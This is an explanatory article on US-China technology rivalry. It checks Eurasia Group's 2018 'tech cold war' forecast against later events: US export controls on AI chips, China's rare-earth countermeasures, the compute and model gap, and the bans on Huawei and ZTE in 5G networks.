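# Eurasia Group's 2018 forecast of a global tech cold war between the United States and China

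## What did Eurasia Group predict in January 2018?

Eurasia Group is a New York consultancy that advises investors and companies on political risk, or how elections, laws and disputes between states can change what a business is worth. On 2 January 2018 it published its annual list of ten such risks. It ranked a "global tech cold war" third, using the term for a rivalry between the United States and China over who develops advanced technology, who sells it to the rest of the world and who sets the rules for it.

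The political scientist Ian Bremmer founded Eurasia Group in 1998, and its early work dealt with the former Soviet states. The firm describes itself as the first company devoted solely to explaining politics to investors and business decision-makers. Bremmer wrote the 2018 list with the firm's chairman, Cliff Kupchan, a former State Department official who specialises in Russia and Iran.

Eurasia Group's annual list is called Top Risks. The web page for that year's edition, *Top Risks for 2018* (2018), defines it as a forecast of the political risks most likely to play out over the year. Each edition also includes a few "red herrings", which Eurasia Group (2018) described in its press release as issues that get media attention but are unlikely to cause much trouble that year.

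Bremmer and Kupchan did not explain in 2018 how they ordered the risks. Bremmer later said, in Big Think's *The 10 biggest world threats of 2023, ranked*, that the 2023 ranking combines impact, imminence and likelihood. If the 2018 ranking did too, the tech cold war's third place did not mean that it was the third most probable risk. In *Top Risks 2018*, Bremmer and Kupchan (2018) gave percentages only for whether Theresa May would remain British prime minister (55% that she would survive the year, 30% that her party would replace her, 15% for early elections). They gave no probability for the tech cold war, so nobody can check whether they were too confident about it.

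### What was already visible

Much of the rivalry was already public by then. Since 2015 Beijing had been running Made in China 2025, an industrial programme to make Chinese firms more competitive and less reliant on foreign suppliers in ten advanced sectors. In July 2017 China's State Council added a plan for artificial intelligence. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan was for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The State Council conceded in the plan that China still lacked major original results in areas including basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

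Eurasia Group knew this material firsthand because its analyst Paul Triolo was one of the plan's four translators. The Chinese industry ministry followed in December with an action plan for 2018–2020, and Triolo and Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security wrote the English version, DigiChina's *Translation*.

The US Trade Representative, Robert Lighthizer, opened an investigation of China on 18 August 2017 under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to retaliate against unfair trade practices. His office said it would examine whether Chinese policies on technology transfer, intellectual property and innovation were unreasonable or discriminatory and burdened US commerce (USTR 2017).

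Chinese investors were also finding it harder to buy American companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign acquisitions for security risks. On the day Top Risks came out, the payments company Ant Financial, an Alibaba affiliate, abandoned its $1.2 billion merger with MoneyGram because it could not get CFIUS approval, according to DW's *MoneyGram merger falls through* (2018). Shearman & Sterling's *Ant Financial and MoneyGram Terminate Merger Agreement Due to CFIUS Concerns* (2018) compares the case with two earlier ones, the 2016 attempt by Chinese investors to buy the chip-equipment maker Aixtron and the purchase of Lattice Semiconductor, which the Trump administration stopped in September 2017. Unlike those deals, the MoneyGram merger did not involve chips, and the concern was access to Americans' personal financial data.

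Eurasia Group was partly predicting that things already under way would continue. It wrote that the race "is underway" and that the struggle for markets "will continue to rage".

### The three fault lines

Bremmer and Kupchan divided the tech cold war into what they called the key fault lines of 2018, beginning with the race for breakthrough technology, above all AI and supercomputing. They thought the winner could well dominate the coming decades, economically and geopolitically. They believed the United States had the best talent, but China was training many more technologists. They also expected Beijing to keep investing in research and hardware, and thought it could steer its companies, while Washington had far less control over its own. They called the race tight and did not pick a favourite.

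Ten days later, in an interview published as Carnegie Council's *Top Risks and Ethical Decisions 2018 with Eurasia Group's Ian Bremmer* (2018), Bremmer said the winner would depend on how AI progressed. If progress resembled the Manhattan Project and depended on computing power and the number of people working on the problem, China would win because it could devote the most resources to one big effort. If it resembled the search for clean energy, with many dead ends and a few surprises, the Americans would win because they were better at creative destruction. The written report includes neither this argument nor any other theory of how AI advances.

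The second fault line ran through other countries, which would have to choose between American and Chinese products and standards. Bremmer and Kupchan named Africa, India, Brazil "and even Europe". They expected the two rivals to compete in civilian infrastructure (from fibre-optic cable to cloud storage), in consumer goods such as smartphones, and in government procurement and security equipment. They thought the last mattered most, by analogy with arms sales. A government that builds its cybersecurity on another government's technology becomes technically dependent on it for a long time, which creates a political tie.

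China had been selling on low prices and on the distrust of American technology that followed Edward Snowden's disclosures of US surveillance in 2013, but the quality of its products had been a weakness. Bremmer and Kupchan thought Chinese products were getting better just as Europeans and others had begun to ask whether they were safe to buy. They did not say which effect would be stronger. They were more definite in their chapter on the year's top risk, China's growing influence, where they predicted that China's economic weight would align smaller nations' technology sectors with Chinese standards and firms. They also expected governments worried about social unrest to find China's state-led model attractive.

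Finally, Eurasia Group described the fragmentation of the "tech commons". It did not define the phrase, but its examples suggest that it covers the internet, cross-border data flows, and the hardware and software suppliers that countries share. More than 700 million Chinese internet users were already behind the Great Firewall, China's online censorship system. China, Russia and other states were passing strict cybersecurity laws, considering barriers to cross-border data and trying to depend less on Western equipment. The United States was taking a harder line on foreign investment in its technology firms. Europe was preoccupied with data privacy and wary of American surveillance.

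### The predicted harms

Bremmer and Kupchan expected fragmentation to do economic damage first. State-promoted and private corporations would begin to work as quasi-monopolies, each in its own sphere of influence, and markets would become less competitive and so less efficient. They didn't explain why, but if governments keep foreign suppliers away, the remaining firms face less pressure to cut prices or improve their products. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the second fault line, because a country where American and Chinese suppliers are bidding for the same network should have more competition, at least until the government signs a contract. The argument works better for the rivals' home markets, and for countries that have already chosen, than for the contested ones.

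The other harm was to security, which Eurasia Group called perhaps the most important and the most immediate. Computer viruses cross borders, and a purely domestic antivirus company is poorly placed to stop them, presumably because it sees only the attacks on its own customers, though Eurasia Group did not give this reason. It also said that innovation is harder without international partnerships. It gave each point half a sentence, without a supporting case or an estimate of size. Nor did it weigh these points against the risk that a government buying critical equipment abroad may be giving a foreign power a way in, although that concern was driving much of the behaviour it described. Whether fragmentation makes a country less safe on balance depends on which danger is larger, and Eurasia Group did not address that question.

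### The numbers

A graphic in the chapter set the two countries side by side. Its main figures were these:

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Internet users | 246 million | 773 million |
| Machines among the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, 2017 | 143 | 202 |
| Operational robots, 2017 estimate | 250,000 | 340,000 |
| Top AI startups | 75 | 8 |
| Mobile payments, 2016 | $112 billion | $5.5 trillion |

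Another row described American technology firms as operating with limited regard for Washington's priorities, and Chinese firms as having to keep national goals in mind. Together the rows support the claim of a tight race, with China ahead on scale and the United States ahead on new companies. In the Carnegie Council interview, Bremmer used the supercomputer count, among other things, to argue that China had become a "global tech superpower", which it had not been five years earlier.

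The individual comparisons are weaker than they look. The supercomputer figures come from the TOP500 ranking of November 2017. Feldman (2017) noted in *China Pulls Ahead of U.S. in Latest TOP500 List* that the United States had led by 169 to 160 only six months before. China was also ahead in combined performance, with 35.4% of the list's total against 29.6%. However, 471 of the 500 machines used processors from Intel, an American company, so at least 173 of China's 202 machines ran on Intel chips. The count showed who owned the machines but not who could make them, and much of the later conflict was about that difference. The count was also an imperfect guide to what people in AI now call compute, which is the processing power used to train and run AI models and comes mostly from specialised chips. Only 102 of the 500 systems had accelerators or coprocessors, and 86 of those used graphics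 chips from Nvidia, another American company.

The startup row probably comes from a list of 100 promising AI companies by the research firm CB Insights, one of the graphic's sources. Fortune (2018) counted 76 American companies on that list, one more than in the graphic, but the best-funded was Bytedance, a Chinese company with $3.1 billion in funding. Counting companies gives Bytedance the same weight as the smallest firm on the list.

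China Daily's *China outpaces US on mobile payments* (2017), relaying a Financial Times report, attributes the Chinese mobile payments figure to the consultancy iResearch and the American one to Forrester Research. The ratio is about 49 to 1. But iResearch's estimates for the same year vary with what they include, and a larger one of $8.51 trillion, cited in CGAP's *What Can Mobile Money Make Possible?*, would make the ratio about 76 to 1. China clearly leads on either estimate, but how that lead relates to the race for AI is less clear. Heavy use of payment apps yields a lot of consumer data, and Bremmer counted data among China's strengths, but the American figure may have more to do with how many Americans already had credit cards.

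### What the forecast left out

The 2018 report omits several topics that readers may now associate with the phrase "tech cold war". Its 25 pages do not mention 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, which operators first deployed commercially around 2019. The nearest phrase is "ultra-fast networks", in a sentence about the long-term convergence of AI, big data and connectivity. The report does not use the words "chip" or "semiconductor", or name Huawei or ZTE, the Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. It also does not discuss open-weight models, which are AI models whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them.

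The report's most consequential gap is export controls, the rules that require a government licence to send specified goods, software or know-how to certain buyers or countries. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules. It also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which suppliers may not send controlled American items without a licence. The report comes closest to the subject in a chart on protectionism, which includes the label "Export taxes or restriction". Bremmer and Kupchan considered American restrictions on Chinese investment in the United States, but did not discuss restrictions on exports of American technology.

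Eurasia Group imagined a contest between a state and a set of companies, in which the US government had a fairly small part. It listed the Trump White House as a red herring, and expected from it some executive orders and a limited set of legislative priorities but "almost nothing that moves the needle on policy". In its chapter on protectionism, it thought that governments now preferred subsidies, bailouts and "buy local" rules to tariffs. In the Carnegie Council interview, Bremmer said there were really only two combatants, Silicon Valley and Beijing.

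The 2018 report does not use the terms "decoupling" or "bifurcation". Decoupling is the reduction of technology, investment and research ties between the United States and China, whether governments order it or markets cause it. Bifurcation is its strongest form, in which the world has two technology systems, one led by the United States and one by China. The report's phrase "respective spheres of influence" suggests bifurcation, but the fragments it describes do not form two blocs, because Russia was building its own barriers and Europe distrusted both Chinese equipment and American surveillance. Eurasia Group discussed a two-way split more directly in a November 2018 paper on 5G.

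Bremmer went further in speech than the written forecast did. On the day of publication, in remarks quoted in CBS News' *China tops Eurasia Group's list of 2018 geopolitical risks*, he tied the technology contest to a looming trade conflict. He said that other countries and companies would be asking whom they needed to "play with" and that the confrontation would play out that year. In the Carnegie Council interview, he called the two technology systems "increasingly separate" and the contest zero-sum. That claim was doubtful in a year when most of China's top supercomputers ran on Intel processors. In *To Keep You Up At Night*, from the firm's media arm, Kliment called the rivalry a new "space race".

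### Statements that events can test

Only some of the report's claims carry the date 2018, and several could take decades to settle. These are the ones concrete enough to check:

- Tensions over the internet and technology would play an important role for global markets in 2018.
- The United States and China would run a close race in AI and supercomputing, with the best talent still in the United States and heavy Chinese spending on research and hardware.
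- Beijing would have more control over its leading technology companies than Washington over its own.
- Governments in Africa, India, Brazil and Europe would have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers, and their choices in security equipment would create lasting political ties.
- Chinese products would keep improving while more buyers questioned their security.
- China, Russia and others would tighten cybersecurity laws, restrict data flows and cut their reliance on Western hardware and software.
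- The United States would take a harder line on foreign investment in its technology firms.
- Large firms would become quasi-monopolies within separate spheres of influence, and markets would become less efficient.
- Cybersecurity would get worse, and innovation harder, as international partnerships fell away.

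## How far have export controls separated American and Chinese AI and computing?

The 2018 forecast did not mention export controls, but within months they became Washington's main tool in the rivalry. They have helped keep Chinese hardware far behind American hardware. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of work by the research group Epoch AI, projects that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much compute in 2026 as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. But the two countries' best AI models are only months apart, partly because Chinese companies have kept finding ways to use American chips.

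### How the controls work

Whether an American exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it. Most goods don't need one. Exporters of sensitive goods apply to BIS, which announces in advance how it will judge applications. A "presumption of denial" means that BIS will nearly always refuse, while "case-by-case review" gives the applicant a real chance. A denial order is harsher than being on the Entity List because it cuts a company off from American items altogether.

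These rules also apply to American goods after they leave the country and to some foreign goods, including those made with specified American technology or equipment (the "foreign direct product rule"). Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so a Taiwanese factory may need permission from the US government to deliver a chip that a Chinese company designed, even if the chip never enters the United States.

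### From one company to a whole industry

ZTE was the first company affected by the controls. It had pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American equipment to Iran. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then concluded that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff responsible, and on 15 April 2018 it barred American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. By 9 May ZTE's main operations had stopped because it could not build its products without American chips. President Trump intervened, saying too many Chinese jobs were at stake. ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, put $400 million in escrow and replace its board, and BIS lifted the ban on 13 July. The episode showed how dependent a large Chinese company could be on American suppliers, and that the White House would give up a security measure in exchange for other things.

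The Export Control Reform Act, enacted on 13 August 2018, made BIS's export control powers permanent and required it to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" to control. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, enacted the same day, let CFIUS review some minority stakes in companies with critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Previously, CFIUS could act only if the foreign buyer gained control. Eurasia Group had expected this harder line on investment. Since January 2025, the Treasury has also prohibited some American investments in Chinese chips, AI and quantum computing and required notice of others.

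BIS put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List in May 2019. Google could no longer supply its apps for new Huawei phones, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could still make the chips Huawei designed. BIS blocked this in May 2020 by widening the foreign direct product rule, and in August it extended the rule to chips designed by other companies. Huawei sold its Honor phone brand, and its revenue fell by 29% in 2021. But in August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor from SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, and by 2024 its revenue had recovered to within about 3% of its 2020 peak.

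Until 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had mostly dealt with one company at a time. On 7 October that year, it restricted a class of technology for all of China. According to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the new rule covered advanced computing chips, supercomputers, and the equipment China would need to make advanced semiconductors itself.

The rule covered only chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data exchange and sold the resulting chips to China as the A800 and H800. BIS changed the thresholds a year later, effective 17 November 2023. It also began to require licences for controlled chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains.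 Nvidia responded with the H20, which calculates far more slowly but has plenty of memory, making it useful for running trained models.

### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule" to control the supply of AI chips worldwide. The rule would have given close allies nearly unrestricted access, capped exports to most other countries and excluded China. It also covered the trained parameters of some advanced models. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

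The H20 went through a similar cycle within a few months. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on inventory and commitments it could no longer use. In July officials promised to grant the licences, and in August Trump said the government would take 15% of the revenue from those sales.

He went further in December, offering China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register on 15 January, moved the H200 and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the government wanted 25% this time, and seems to have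 tied the easier treatment to a tariff on chips shipped through the United States to foreign buyers.

Meanwhile Chinese companies could rent better chips than they could buy. BIS held in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Megaspeed, for example, built data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology groups, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole*.

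The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against this trade in November 2026. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that this meant the Commerce Department had resisted to the end.

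The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its main terms. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

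BIS also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for American-owned buyers, and made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. In the same document, it formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, which it had stopped enforcing eighteen months earlier.

### What a Chinese AI company could get

Take an imaginary AI company in Beijing with no military customers and no place on the Entity List. Its legal options under American rules changed as follows:

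| Date | Buy for use in China | Rent in a data centre abroad |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Nvidia's V100, then its best data-centre chip, with no licence | The same chip |
| November 2022 | The A800, but not the faster-communicating A100 or the newer H100 without a licence | A100s, and H100s as they became available |
| August 2025 | The H20, if Nvidia had a licence | Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell |
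| December 2026 | The H200, if BIS approved the sale | Advanced chips up to the new threshold; above it, new supplies need a licence and existing services have 90 days to get one |

The right-hand column hardly changed for almost nine years. For most of the time that American officials described controls on AI chips as a national security priority, a Chinese company with enough money could train a model on the best hardware available, as long as the hardware was outside China, in Malaysia for example.

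The company might also have tried to buy chips through a Malaysian subsidiary. Such purchases had required a licence since November 2023, but some sellers may have acted as if no licence was needed after BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule. According to Quartz (2026), the question was whether Chinese companies had obtained Blackwell processors this way. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that the licence requirement had never lapsed (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*).

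### China's countermeasures

China's strongest leverage was its near-monopoly on processing rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and other products. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for several days.

At the end of September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. On 9 October China responded by adding five more rare earths to its export controls and, nearly copying the US foreign direct product rule, claiming authority over foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese material. Both sides backed down within a month. BIS suspended its ownership rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), and China agreed to issue general licences for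 rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. So by late 2025 each government could halt factories in the other country, which limited how far either could tighten its controls.

Beijing also spent heavily on replacing American chips. The third round of its national semiconductor fund, set up in May 2024, had 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Beijing then discouraged purchases of the chips that Washington still allowed. In July 2025, two weeks after the H20's return, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025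 to about $50 million in the quarter ending in October.

China has since moved to restrict exports of its own AI. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict the deployment of listed models overseas but not foreigners' access to them through websites and apps, and it exempts technology already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until the list is final, companies must register such exports in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). In 2018 Eurasia Group described China as trying to rely less on foreign technology, but did not picture it having AI that it would want to keep from others.

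### The hardware gap

Updating Eurasia Group's 2018 comparison of supercomputers with current TOP500 counts would overstate China's decline. In 2017 China led the United States by 202 systems to 143. On the November 2026 list China has 18 and the United States 163, Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports. The list is incomplete because operators choose whether to enter, and China stopped submitting new systems in 2023 after years of export controls, according to Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026). China returned in June 2026 with one large system, LineShine in Shenzhen, which entered in first place. TOP500 (2026) notes that nobody has reported another big Chinese system since.

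LineShine is an impressive piece of independent engineering but a poor guide to AI capacity. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, describes a machine built from custom Chinese processors with no separate AI accelerators, though he notes that neither the chips' manufacturer nor the production process is public. He gives its theoretical peak in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI, as about 11 exaflops (quintillions of operations per second). About 11,000 H100s would match that, and the largest AI data centres have many times as many chips. Most of their owners, including American cloud companies, do not enter the ranking. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that LineShine would not make the top five if they did.

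Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They counted cooling units in satellite photographs to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips the site probably held. They estimated that it had about 113,000 working Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, but even the top of the range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. They found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

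Chinese companies have had much more compute than these sites suggest, because much of it is abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, puts the capacity they rent abroad in 2026 at the equivalent of 1 million H100s. If that is right, it is about twelve times Horinger's capacity. It is also more than the combined power of the 907,000 Ascend 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026, which come to about 690,000 H100s at Cottier and Bye's conversion rate. The article also gives a forecast of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027, but that forecast dates from October, before the new rule, so the growth may not happen.

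Smugglers also brought AI chips into China, though the number is very uncertain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with 140,000 as their middle figure.

### The gap in models

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the gap in hardware would suggest. In *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) says the American lead had been three to six months and is now stretching to nine. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the possible upper end. These figures are rough because the lead depends on which models and tests one compares, and because American companies keep some of their best models unreleased.

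China is only months behind despite having much less hardware, partly because performance rises slowly with compute, so a laboratory with a tenth of the chips gets a model more than a tenth as good. Chinese developers can also learn from what others have already done, including by "distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Parekh lists distillation, smuggled chips and rented chips as the things that kept China close, and Washington and the American laboratories moved against all three in November 2026. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that China can keep up using only its own technology, which its companies have not yet had to do.

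DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose cheap and capable models alarmed American investors in January 2025, has relied on both countries' hardware. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip that was legal to sell to China until the 2023 rule. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a successor on Huawei's chips, then gone back to Nvidia's for training while using Huawei's to run the model. By December 2026 the company said that Huawei's Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Serving users is easier than training, where thousands of chips must work together for weeks, so this progress does not yet make DeepSeek independent of American chips.

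### Did the controls slow China down or make it self-reliant?

The best evidence that export controls slowed China comes from chip manufacturing. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 6 million, and that each Huawei chip will have about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. SMIC cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC because it cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Somala and Bye do not expect Chinese substitutes until after 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by making larger chips and wiring up to 8,192 of them into one system, but Somala and Bye still expect it to remain about four years behind through 2030. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

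Even Huawei's current output depends partly on foreign factories. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that shell companies had violated the controls by obtaining more than 2 million chip dies from TSMC for Huawei's Ascend 910B.

Critics of the controls argue that they gave Huawei customers that no subsidy could buy. Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia, whose chips were faster and whose software their engineers already knew. Once Washington could cut off the supply, these companies had a reason to tolerate the defects in Huawei's products and help fix them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick accepted part of this argument when he defended the H20's return in July 2025, saying that he wanted Chinese developers to stay dependent on American technology. LineShine's timing also fits the argument, since Dongarra dates the start of its hardware development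 to 2023, the year after the October rule.

But Beijing wanted self-reliance long before that. It set up the national chip fund in 2014 and launched Made in China 2025 in 2015, so not all of the later progress was a reaction to American policy. The regulator also had to tell Chinese buyers to stop ordering Nvidia's chips, which shows that they had not really switched to domestic ones.

I think the slowdown is the better supported of the two claims, at least for this decade. Without the controls, China would make fewer of its own chips but have far more compute, because what Huawei can sell depends on what SMIC can make. The repeated reversals probably gave Washington the drawbacks of both strict and loose controls, since Chinese companies had good reason to prepare for a cut-off and, until November 2026, a legal way to avoid most of its effects.

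## Has the world technology market split in two?

The world has not divided into an American and a Chinese technology market. The United States and China have each largely closed their mobile networks and other sensitive systems to the other's suppliers, and several US allies have shut out Chinese equipment too. But many countries still buy from both sides, and some American companies run Chinese AI models. Engineers from both countries are still writing a common standard for the next generation of mobile networks.

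### The 2018 paper on 5G

*Top Risks 2018* said that other countries would have to choose between American and Chinese products, but not how they would choose. That November Eurasia Group published a more specific paper on 5G by Paul Triolo and Kevin Allison. In its summary of their findings, Eurasia Group (2018) predicted that the United States and like-minded allies would keep trying to exclude Chinese suppliers. This would delay 5G in some countries, because the remaining suppliers would first have to invest in factories and staff. Poorer countries would find Chinese equipment hard to refuse, especially when it came with Chinese loans.

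Triolo and Allison also thought a divided 5G network would raise the risk of "two separate, politically divided and potentially noninteroperable technology spheres of influence", in which equipment from one sphere might not work with equipment from the other. They described this risk as growing but gave no date or probability. That same month, Allison wrote that political tension was already pushing the two countries' technology sectors apart and could make 5G more expensive for everyone.

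### Who shut out Huawei and ZTE

Australia had already warned its operators, on 23 August 2018, against using 5G suppliers that a foreign government could order to break Australian law. Other governments had thought such suppliers could safely provide the radio network (masts and antennas) if they were kept out of the core, the central computers that route traffic and hold subscribers' data. The Australian government argued that 5G moves sensitive functions out of the core, so keeping these suppliers out of the core would no longer be enough.

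New Zealand's intelligence agency blocked one operator's plan to use Huawei equipment in November 2018, and Japan effectively excluded Huawei and ZTE from government purchases that December. Sweden barred both companies from 5G in 2020, and Canada did so in 2022. The US Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new equipment from either company in November 2022. India never published a ban, but it left both companies out of its 5G trials in 2021, and its two largest operators built 5G without them.

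Britain reversed its policy on Huawei because of American chip controls. In January 2020 it allowed the company to supply up to 35% of its 5G radio network. After BIS tightened the controls on Huawei that May, British security officials could no longer be confident about what components the company would use instead. In July the government ordered operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027.

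The European Union never agreed to ban Huawei and ZTE. Its members diverged after a joint set of recommendations in 2020 (Rühlig, 2025). By January 2026, 13 of the 27 had taken concrete measures against the two companies, according to The Next Web's *Germany and Spain push back on Brussels’ plans to ban Huawei gear* (2026). Huawei equipment was still in about 60% of German 5G radio sites in late 2024. German operators must remove critical Chinese components from their core networks by the end of 2026 and face a second deadline, for the radio network, at the end of 2029. France has postponed its deadline for less sensitive sites to 2032, according to Cullen International's *Update on 5G security measures across Europe* (2025).

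In January 2026 the European Commission proposed to make the exclusion of high-risk suppliers compulsory. It wanted the power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks, and to give mobile operators at most 36 months to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their networks. Germany and Spain led the opposition. By the end of November, member governments had reportedly dropped the plan to designate countries because they feared Chinese retaliation (Le Monde Informatique, *Cybersecurity Act*, 2026). They kept the power to ban individual companies' equipment (Kitson, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*, 2026). They had also asked for a more flexible deadline (Telecompaper, *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*).

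Part of the disagreement is about what makes equipment dangerous. The Austrian operator Magenta Telekom opposes excluding manufacturers solely because of their origin and wants objective certification instead, according to People's Daily Online's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026). Inspectors can find flaws in the equipment they examine for certification, but they cannot tell whether a supplier would obey a later government order to send out a malicious update, which was Australia's concern in 2018.

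GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association, estimates that removing Huawei and ZTE gear would cost up to $46 billion, about three times the European Commission's figure, according to *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear* (Huang, 2026). The association's members would pay for the removal, so the association has a reason to estimate high.

### Who sells where

Huawei has survived the bans by selling more where it is still welcome. The research firm Omdia ranked suppliers by their 2025 revenue from radio networks, and TelecomTV's *RAN market stabilises at $35bn* (2026) gives the top three in each region:

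| Region | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Ericsson | Nokia | Samsung |
| Europe | Ericsson | Nokia | Huawei |
| Asia and Oceania | Huawei | ZTE | Ericsson |
| Middle East and Africa | Huawei | Nokia | Ericsson |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Huawei | Ericsson | Nokia |

Only North America has no Chinese company in its top three. China is closing its own market in a similar way. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Ericsson and Nokia's combined share of Chinese mobile networks had fallen from 12% in 2020 to 4% in 2024.

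Chinese and Western suppliers compete outside these two home markets. In the first half of 2025, Huawei had 21% of telecoms equipment revenue outside China, compared with 17% for Nokia and 16% for Ericsson, according to TelecomLead's *Huawei hikes share in global telecom equipment market*. A year later, Huawei had gained share outside China, while Ericsson and Nokia had together lost about three percentage points, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Telecom Equipment Market Extends Recovery as AI Infrastructure Spending Accelerates* (2026). Triolo and Allison were right that poorer countries would keep buying Chinese equipment.

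Bans on Huawei and ZTE reduce competition in the countries that impose them. The two are among five companies that together earn 96% of the world's radio-network revenue, according to Fierce Network's *RAN market growth continues in 2Q 2026, says Dell’Oro Group* (2026). A country that excludes both has three large suppliers left, none of them American.

### Did exclusion delay 5G?

There is little sign of a long national delay in launching 5G. American operators launched it in April 2019, about seven months before China's. Telstra, Australia's largest operator, followed in May, nine months after the Australian ban. India did not launch until October 2022, but it had waited until that summer to auction 5G spectrum. It then built its networks quickly without Huawei or ZTE, and Ericsson expected it to have 394 million 5G subscriptions by the end of 2025.

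Some companies suffered. TPG, which was building Australia's fourth mobile network with Huawei equipment, abandoned the project in January 2019 and blamed the ban. The British government predicted in July 2020 that its restrictions would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. Britain nevertheless met its target of basic 5G coverage for most of the population five years early. The rollout might have been faster still with Huawei, so the prediction could still be right, but a serious delay seems unlikely.

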